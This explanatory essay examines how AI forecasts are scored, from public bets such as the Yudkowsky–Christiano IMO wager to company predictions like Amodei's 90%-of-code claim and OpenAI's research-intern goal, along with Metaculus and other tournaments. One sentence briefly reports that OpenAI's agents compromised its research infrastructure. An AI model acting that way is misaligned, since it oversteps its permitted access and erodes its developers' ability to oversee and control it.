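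The defenders' argument also limits what Yudkowsky can claim. If his view yields no predictions about the years before AGI, he cannot take credit for predicting what happens in them, and he can hardly call other people's reactions to Gato predictable.

### Reasons instead of probabilities

Some writers think forecasts of AGI should consist mainly of arguments. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, made this case in his essay "Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning". *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) quotes his claim that AGI predictions are far from meeting the conditions that make it useful to combine many people's forecasts. The post comes from FutureSearch, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells AI-generated forecasts with their reasoning attached.

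The FutureSearch post blames the design of tournaments. Organisers need thirty or more questions to identify the best forecasters, which leaves little time for each. In one study of AI risk, participants averaged 55 hours on 38 questions, less than an hour and a half each. The writer spent half a day on one US Supreme Court case that he considered easy, and his model was still improving. A crowd's published probability usually reveals little about the facts and models that produced it, so readers cannot use it to correct their own understanding of the world.

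A reader objected that writing out reasons takes effort, and that people rightly rely on weather forecasts without studying the model. The reader added that people can use bare numbers to see when opinion has shifted and where two people disagree, which helps those two decide what to argue about. The reader also suspected that some decision-makers ask for reasons because they don't trust the forecasts, in which case better explanations might not satisfy them.

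Anyone who has built a model of AI progress can publish both the model and the probability it implies. Specialists can inspect the argument behind a forecast and may learn little from the forecaster's past scores. A track record is more useful to readers who cannot tell a good argument about AI from a bad one. If a commentator publishes only arguments, those readers have little except reputation to judge by.

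Published records could also make people too deferential. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, has warned that people may start adjusting their views to each other's reputations instead of examining the evidence. If ten commentators copy the one with the best score, their agreement is no more informative than that one person's opinion. A forecaster with a good record could also use it to win support for a bad prediction when the stakes were highest. But people defer to famous commentators even without scored records. Garfinkel (2022) discussed one such case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

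### What a public bet can show

A commentator who bets on a forecast commits to a dated claim and gives an opponent a reason to check it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked credibility, not money, on whether an AI built before the competition would earn a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

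In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, in a statement quoted on the programmer Willison's blog. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a market on the bet at Manifold, a play-money prediction site, resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had to clarify the terms. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which would have allowed a system built after that summer's competition. Traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* also argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only a system built before the 2025 competition would count.

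Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One reader of Christiano's post had said 30%. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16%, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he won. Yudkowsky didn't name one, so Christiano treated 16% as Yudkowsky's forecast.

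Christiano measured the credit in bits. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a change of one bit. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later decided that even the twofold change was too much to recommend, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. It would take five wins like this one, on independent questions, to move the observer from even odds to about 30 to 1.

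The bet was only partly relevant to their larger disagreements. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas of research, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low. He had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these competitions, and that forecast held up better. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that the models that reached gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

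Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a bet closer to their real dispute. Yudkowsky suggested several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but could not find satisfactory terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Yudkowsky has made one bet on this subject, giving the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on AI ending the world by 2030, though *Biological Anchors* describes Yudkowsky as not entirely serious.

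Bets with sceptics are easier to arrange when they concern something visible. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out. If a user asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, it produced the right sort of objects in the wrong arrangement. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought a few months of research might fix this. Commenters disagreed, and he bet one of them $100 that AI would master "image compositionality" by June 2025. He announced his victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

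Alexander's win is evidence that he judged the pace of image generation better than his opponent did, but it is only one result. A sceptic can also lose a bet without changing their mind. In the discussion of another bet, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one sceptic gave AI a 30% to 35% chance of winning even if it had not trained on earlier competition problems, but said a gold medal would not mean that AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because research requires different abilities.

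### Scoring people who never agreed to it

Most commentators don't register forecasts, so other people have tried to score their public statements. Arb, a research consultancy, did this for the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had all died and so couldn't clarify what they had meant. A developer has since begun using language models to automate most of Arb's steps, hoping to assess many more people.

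In March 2026 a user of the forum LessWrong proposed a public tracker of predictions by influential AI commentators. Anyone could submit a prediction from an interview, podcast or article, and a moderator would add it to the speaker's record. The user argued that commentators currently benefit from being vague, because those who commit themselves take a risk that others avoid. To limit deference, the site would accept only views that people had reached for themselves. The user had tried to build it with an AI coding tool, found it too much work for one sitting and asked for collaborators.

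A commentator's score depends heavily on how the scorer turns their words into a claim that can be true or false. Armstrong and Sotala would use Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 without changing it. But the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and a scorer would have to read his paper closely to work out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala advise looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, and warn against exaggerating an opponent's claims or toning down a friend's.

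People may disagree about whether even an apparently clear milestone has been reached. Jotto999 had heard people say that everyone will know when AGI has arrived. But a reader of *Broad Timelines* expected people to argue for years over whether AI has become able to take over from humanity.

Scores become even more arbitrary when the scorer adds probabilities after the forecast was made. Suppose a commentator says an event is "likely" and it does not happen. A scorer who reads "likely" as 60% records a Brier score of 0.36, and one who reads it as 90% records 0.81. The LessWrong proposal would avoid this for vague statements by giving a rough verdict, marked as uncertain, instead of a Brier score.

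Language models can judge forecasts faster, but they may be lenient. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asked two AI models to grade predictions for that year. One prediction was that AI could create a decent visual novel, a type of text-based game, from a one-paragraph instruction. Both models rated this as probably true, citing games whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had put more work into most of those games than the prediction allowed.

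The choice of whom to score can distort the results even if every verdict is fair. The developer who is automating Arb's method asked readers whose record to examine. One said he could name Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising claims about language models, but admitted he would do so only because he disagreed with Marcus and expected him to look bad. He recommended picking less famous forecasters more or less at random, and said he would not show policymakers results from a hand-picked group. Another reader wanted the exact wording of every statement, or at least of a large random sample, so that outsiders could check whether the predictions were chosen with the same bias.

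Yudkowsky's defenders accused Jotto999 of a double standard because he had refused to count Yudkowsky's unscored successes as a track record, yet had shared Garfinkel's post, which criticised Yudkowsky's past views without scoring them. Jotto999 answered that anyone who claims to have anticipated events invites people to point out statements that look wrong. After readers showed Garfinkel a more favourable interpretation of one of his examples, he wrote that he would add caveats to it or leave it out.

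Companies may have a stronger motive than volunteers to score pundits. According to the Hindustan Times, in September 2026 the forecasting start-up Preseen was trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which pundits its software should take into account. If Preseen kept the scores private, they could still improve its forecasts, but they would not help the pundits' readers or give the pundits any more reason to speak precisely.

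## AI companies that announce dated predictions and judge them themselves

Executives of AI companies also make public predictions about AI. Unlike most commentators, they have the data that would settle their predictions, and they can influence how those predictions turn out. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

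### Ninety percent of the code

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei was discussing jobs when he predicted how much code AI would write. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...", though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. He gave no probability for either claim. Earlier in the conversation, he had expressed 70% or 80% confidence in a broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

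Amodei's twelve-month claim cannot be proved wrong because he said "may". His six-month claim has a number and a deadline, 10 September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant, or whether AI-drafted code counts before someone merges it into a company's shared codebase.

Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code that anyone produces, and on that reading he was far off. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude how the prediction had held up, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of two or more for the prediction to be right.

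Amodei defended his prediction as a claim about Anthropic and similar companies. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

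Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined these statements in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025. He believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers could not check his figures either.

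Some engineers soon reported that AI wrote a higher share of their own code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quoted Boris Cherny as saying he had not written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so he is not a typical user.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged across the company in May at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because it cannot trace everything Claude wrote and because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Those tools' lines could make a large difference. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100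 merged lines, other tools 10 and people 8, excluding the other tools' lines would raise Claude's share from 82% to 91%.

| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Nearest figures | Had it come true by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, anywhere | About 40% in autumn 2025 (Claude's estimate) | No |
| Code that reaches production, anywhere | 20–25% in autumn 2025 (Claude's estimate) | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Greenblatt); over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic) | Probably not |
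| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 (Greenblatt) | Possibly |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 (Greenblatt) | Probably |

To estimate how wrong the prediction was, Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months, and so a roughly 65% chance that it would come true within six. On the merged-code reading, that gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But Greenblatt supplied the 65% himself, after the deadline. He expected Anthropic to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months on a reasonable definition, and Anthropic's figure of over 80% after 14 months fits the later part of that range. So Amodei was too early, but he was right that the share would rise very fast from almost nothing. A technology blogger who had saved the prediction for a year,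 expecting to laugh at it, decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified.

Greenblatt objected less to the missed deadline than to Amodei's failure to admit it. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was speaking of progress in general, but with a margin that wide, almost any six-month forecast could be counted as correct.

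### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI presented its prediction as a goal. Altman announced in October 2025 that the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. His announcement included no test for whether a system qualified as an intern.

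Descriptions of the intern changed over the following year. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* reported that in the October presentation OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that would use massive computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the goal was an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

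The October description required research to go faster, whereas the September definition requires only that the system can do certain tasks. The September definition also omits the word "autonomous". That omission may matter little, since human interns work under direction too, and the earlier descriptions come from other people's accounts of what OpenAI said. More seriously, the September definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one multi-day task in ten would arguably qualify.

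OpenAI did its own measuring, using an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in the latest six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Such tasks take at most a working day, well short of "a few days". The figure does not contradict OpenAI's verdict, because an intervention can count as human direction under the September definition, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a claim to have built an autonomous intern.

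OpenAI also reported that its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such figures.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the same company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI published the unflattering figure on interventions and called its measurements preliminary. But a preregistered target could have settled with less argument whether OpenAI had met its goal. In October 2025, OpenAI could have asked outside researchers to choose 100 tasks that would each take a skilled researcher two to five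 days, and predicted that its system would complete at least half of them without help by the end of September 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested another test when he told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This at least compares the system with actual interns, but it is one employee's opinion, given at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting.

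### Data that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can check a commentator's forecast about unemployment or the share of firms using AI against official figures. But only Anthropic can count the code that Claude merges into its codebase, and it decides what to count and when to publish. Even its published figures can be unclear. *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code per engineer is now eight times higher, but gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one passage and 2024 in another. The difference matters because output had already begun to climb in 2025.

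Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tried to work out from the eightfold increase how much more research each person was doing. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the rest of their work. In a standard economic model, total output then rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time that went to coding. The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this model assumes. It is more sensitive to how many lines AI uses to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model that separates important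 from unimportant code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he noted that some colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic said in April that AI had come nowhere near doubling the overall pace of its progress. This is compatible with a larger gain in its researchers' productivity, because the overall pace also depends on computing power. On one formula that Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.8. But Anthropic has not published its method, so Kwa could not check its estimate. He thought internal data could at least partly settle whether the extra code was useful. Outsiders would still be unable to resolve a forecast made in 2025 that AI would double the output of Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026.

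In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are best placed to track how far AI automates AI research, but expect individual companies to hesitate to share such measures because of competitors, regulators and their reputations. They recommend common measurement standards and forecasting bodies independent of the organisations whose future they predict. These recommendations are arguments, not findings, and language models did most of the drafting under human direction. But in September 2025, an outside auditor with access to the code could have settled whether Amodei's prediction was right if it referred to merged code.

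### Investors, lawyers and employees who trade

Company forecasts also reach people who may invest or apply for a job. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic published its 80% figure as it prepared to go public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Greenblatt argued that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. The same incentive makes a public miss damaging. Greenblatt worried that criticism like his would teach executives to avoid specific predictions, and he promised to make a special effort to praise those who made short-term ones that people could check.

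Lawyers might also prefer vague statements, because an investor who feels misled can point to a precise figure more easily than to a hope. This is a guess, since law firms' publications on forecasting deal with a different risk, employees trading on inside information.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, describes a Google software engineer whom US authorities charged on 27 May 2026. They allege that he used internal data on Google's most popular searches of 2025 to trade more than 20 prediction-market contracts before Google published the rankings, and made about $1.2 million. The firm advises companies to ban employees from trading on any subject connected with their employer or role, and to require those in sensitive jobs to disclose their accounts.

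OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 digital wallets as suspected insider trades on events involving OpenAI, though a suspicious pattern does not prove who placed a bet.

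When Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other organisations in March 2026, few had explicit rules on employees' use of prediction markets. OpenAI bans the use of confidential information, while the storage company Seagate bans its employees from all speculation about Seagate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. Both kinds of rule protect other traders and the company's secrets, but they also stop the people who know most about an AI company's next model from using these markets to build a forecasting record on it. An unpaid forecasting site would not solve the problem, since an engineer who suddenly raised a public forecast from 30% to 95% could be disclosing the same secret.

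### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. It calls a forecast "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts.

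In their Covid-19 example, a forecaster states the probability of a large outbreak. If it is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the outbreak. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. The Brier penalty for any forecast is then easy to calculate.

| Forecast of an outbreak | What happens | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Outbreak | 0.81 |
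| 50% | Outbreak | 0.25 |
| 51% | No outbreak | 0.26 |
| 90% | No outbreak | 0.81 |

No forecast can be correct, because any probability the forecaster announces leads to an outcome that contradicts it. The forecaster scores best by announcing 50%, even though an outbreak is then certain. A forecaster who understands the situation perfectly can therefore score no better than one who answers 50% to every question.

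A company has more control over its own milestones than a forecaster has over an epidemic. Suppose a research project has a 50% chance of meeting its deadline at the current level of effort. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the company moves its best engineers to the project and raises the chance to 90%, it can forecast 90% and expect a score of 0.09. It can also forecast 0%, cancel the project and get a perfect score of 0. OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 had large effects on its own projects. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week.

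Boeken and colleagues propose forecasts that state what will happen under each possible response. The Covid forecaster could say that an outbreak will occur without distancing and will not occur with it, which is correct whatever the government does. OpenAI could give one probability of having an automated researcher by March 2028 if it keeps the project's computing power at the present level, and another if it cuts that power in half.

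Ordinary proper scores do not guarantee honesty when forecasts influence a company's decisions. Suppose a company asks an employee to estimate two projects' chances of success and then pursues the one with the higher estimate. The true chances are 50% for the first project and 10% for the second. If she reports them honestly, the company pursues the first and her expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If she instead reports 5% for the first, the company pursues the second and her expected score is 0.09. Nobody will discover that the 5% was false, because the company never tries the first project. Boeken and colleagues show that some scoring methods avoid this problem, such as by also rewarding forecasters for how well the decision turns out.

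### Targets and warnings

The companies could answer that such statements shouldn't be scored as forecasts. OpenAI called its dates goals and admitted that it might miss them. A company that met every ambitious target it set would probably be setting them too low. Altman also argued that disclosing the goals was in the public interest, given how much such systems could change. If companies expect critics to treat every missed target as a false prediction, they may keep their plans private.

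Forecasts can also serve as warnings. *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which AI systems build their successors and humans risk losing control of them. Anthropic says in it that this future is not inevitable, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules at about the time OpenAI announced its intern. If governments or companies acted on such warnings and progress slowed, a low score for the forecast would be a poor measure of its value.

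This defence suits OpenAI's target better than Amodei's prediction. Amodei said what he thought would happen within six months, and later claimed that it had. But OpenAI could have said that it aimed to have an intern by September 2026 and thought it had a 40% chance of succeeding. That would have let it set an ambitious target and still be scored. Without a probability, a company can take credit if it meets a target and call the target an aspiration if it misses. Readers also do not always distinguish targets from predictions. In 2025 The Information called Pachocki's statement about the intern a "very specific prediction".

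OpenAI's next target is due in March 2028, and its description has already changed. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes an automated researcher that completes large research projects independently. In September 2026, OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision". The company still has 17 months to specify which of these it means, how often the system must succeed and who will check.

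## Public platforms and prize tournaments on AI progress

Public forecasting platforms publish the resolution criteria for a question before forecasters answer it, and someone other than the forecaster normally decides the outcome. OpenAI, by contrast, set its own target and graded the result itself. Metaculus has asked more than a hundred such public questions about AI, so its forecasters now have a track record on the subject.

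### How Metaculus records and scores forecasts

Each Metaculus question has written resolution criteria and a closing date. Forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or draw a curve showing how likely they consider each value if the question asks for a quantity. The site stores every forecast with a timestamp, and a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it or the question closes.

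When Metaculus analyses accuracy, it weights each forecast by how long it stood. Suppose a forecaster says 40% for the first ten days of a question and 90% for the remaining twenty, and the event happens. Her Brier penalties are 0.36 and 0.01, and her score is

(10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.01) / 30 ≈ 0.13

She can't improve it much by switching to 99% on the last evening.

Metaculus also combines its users' forecasts. Its "Community Prediction" is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. Its "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, because crowds tend to be too cautious. Metaculus publishes the track record of both. AI systems now enter some of the site's contests, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

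Anyone who forecasts on Metaculus preregisters without extra work, and both misses and successes count towards the score. Some people republish their results elsewhere. *Personal forecasting retrospective* is one forecaster's review of his own record on several platforms from 2020 to 2022. A reader later urged him to update it, arguing that a clearer record would make both him and the AI 2027 scenario more credible.

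### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts of AI progress. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes for 90 questions between December 2020 and May 2023. Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy, ran the questions in parallel. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists Hypermind's contract at $121,124.

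Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament included questions in each round that would resolve only after the prizes had gone out, because the organisers wanted forecasts for several years ahead but couldn't wait that long to pay the winners. Entrants had to answer these questions to qualify for a prize, but the answers didn't affect the ranking, so a careless answer carried no penalty. Metaculus did tell entrants that these questions might be the most important ones. It also announced a separate $6,500 prize, shared among five people, for the best written analyses of AI's long-term future.

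Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the tournament's results for Open Philanthropy. Of its 111 questions, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each of these, he checked where the true value fell within the range that forecasters had predicted. If forecasters had no bias, the true values should be spread evenly across their ranges. They were when all the questions were combined, but this was because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

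| Type of question | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score of any model on a standard test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance of the best graphics chip per dollar | Expected too much |
| Research output | Number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
| Economy | Market value of certain technology companies | Expected slightly too much, possibly by chance |

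One interpretation is that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged. Prieto doubted that some of the questions were good evidence for this. Some concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes have no graphics chips. Others concerned the number of preprints over six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results describe an earlier period of AI.

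Despite the prizes, the tournament forecasts scored lower than is usual for the site. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of them did no better than the even spread. The questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less effort. Forecasts that resolved about two years after closing were not noticeably worse than those that resolved within one.

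### The record on 152 AI questions

Another analysis in 2023 claimed that Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were close to chance, with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus (2023) replied that this figure covered only some of the questions, and published results for all 152 that had resolved, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numerical. It scored the numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 like the Brier score, with lower scores better.

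| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The numerical forecasts were clearly better than ignorance. Metaculus resampled the questions many times and found less than one chance in a thousand that luck explained the results. The evidence for the yes-or-no forecasts is weaker. Metaculus argued that their score of 0.207 is respectable because many of the questions were hard to predict. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

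However, always answering 50% is an easy standard to beat. If 28% of the events had happened, a constant forecast of 28% would have scored 0.20. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but a forecaster who assumed that most predicted breakthroughs arrive late might have come close. Metaculus did not report this comparison.

A reader of the analysis pointed out that a platform has a conflict of interest when it assesses itself, and asked for the data. An employee replied that anyone could download the forecasts through the site's public interface, and offered to share the code.

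### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a smaller contest that separated benchmarks from other measures of progress. It asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to deceive it. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

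| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June, the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

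Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but wrote that he would very probably have missed the MATH result even without it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast using software without this limit. The group had given about a 75% chance that accuracy on MATH would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

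Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he couldn't check because they hadn't registered any predictions. He challenged them to register some for the following year, and in July 2022 he published his own, with his reasons.

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, found that he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU, but that both results were well within his ranges. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. The experts and superforecasters had made forecasts for 2024, so he compared these with Metaculus's forecasts for that year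 because the results were not yet known.

This ranking is based on two benchmarks, but it improved Steinhardt's opinion of experts as forecasters. His earlier low opinion came from hallway conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament gave formal probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be right. He concluded that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives. He also noted that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't.

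Because he had published his reasons, he could check those as well. He had listed several ways in which MATH scores might rise, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. Most contributed roughly what he expected, but he had forgotten that companies would train larger models on more data. He could not have found this mistake from a probability alone. Publishing reasons with forecasts is a practical answer to the complaint that forecasting tournaments produce numbers without explanations.

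The contest also showed how hard it is to write complete rules. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run programs had scored 84.3% on MATH. One reader thought this should count, since the Metaculus question did not exclude it. Another pointed to a comment from early 2022 that ruled out calculators, because a program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand answers.

One entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the separate tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. When a reader said that prediction markets should welcome such knowledge, the entrant replied that using it would betray the company's trust.

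Both sets of results describe forecasts from 2021 and 2022, and forecasters have since come closer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, forecasters still underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

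### A scoring rule that rewarded exaggeration

A platform's scores are only useful if its scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule used by two other public sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, did not. Good Judgment Open is run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, and CSET-Foretell hosted questions about technology and national security.

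Both sites calculated a Brier penalty for each day and averaged the penalties over the days the question was open. This averaging is a problem when an event can end a question early, because the early forecasts make up the whole average if the event happens soon, but many later days dilute them if it doesn't happen.

Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a model within 100 days. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of a release at the company's conference on day 50, and no chance afterwards. If the release happens, the question closes on day 50 and only her first forecast counts. If it doesn't, she forecasts 0% for the remaining 50 days, which adds no further penalty and so halves her average penalty.

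| Her forecast until day 50 | Score if released | Score if not released | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.168 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.150 |

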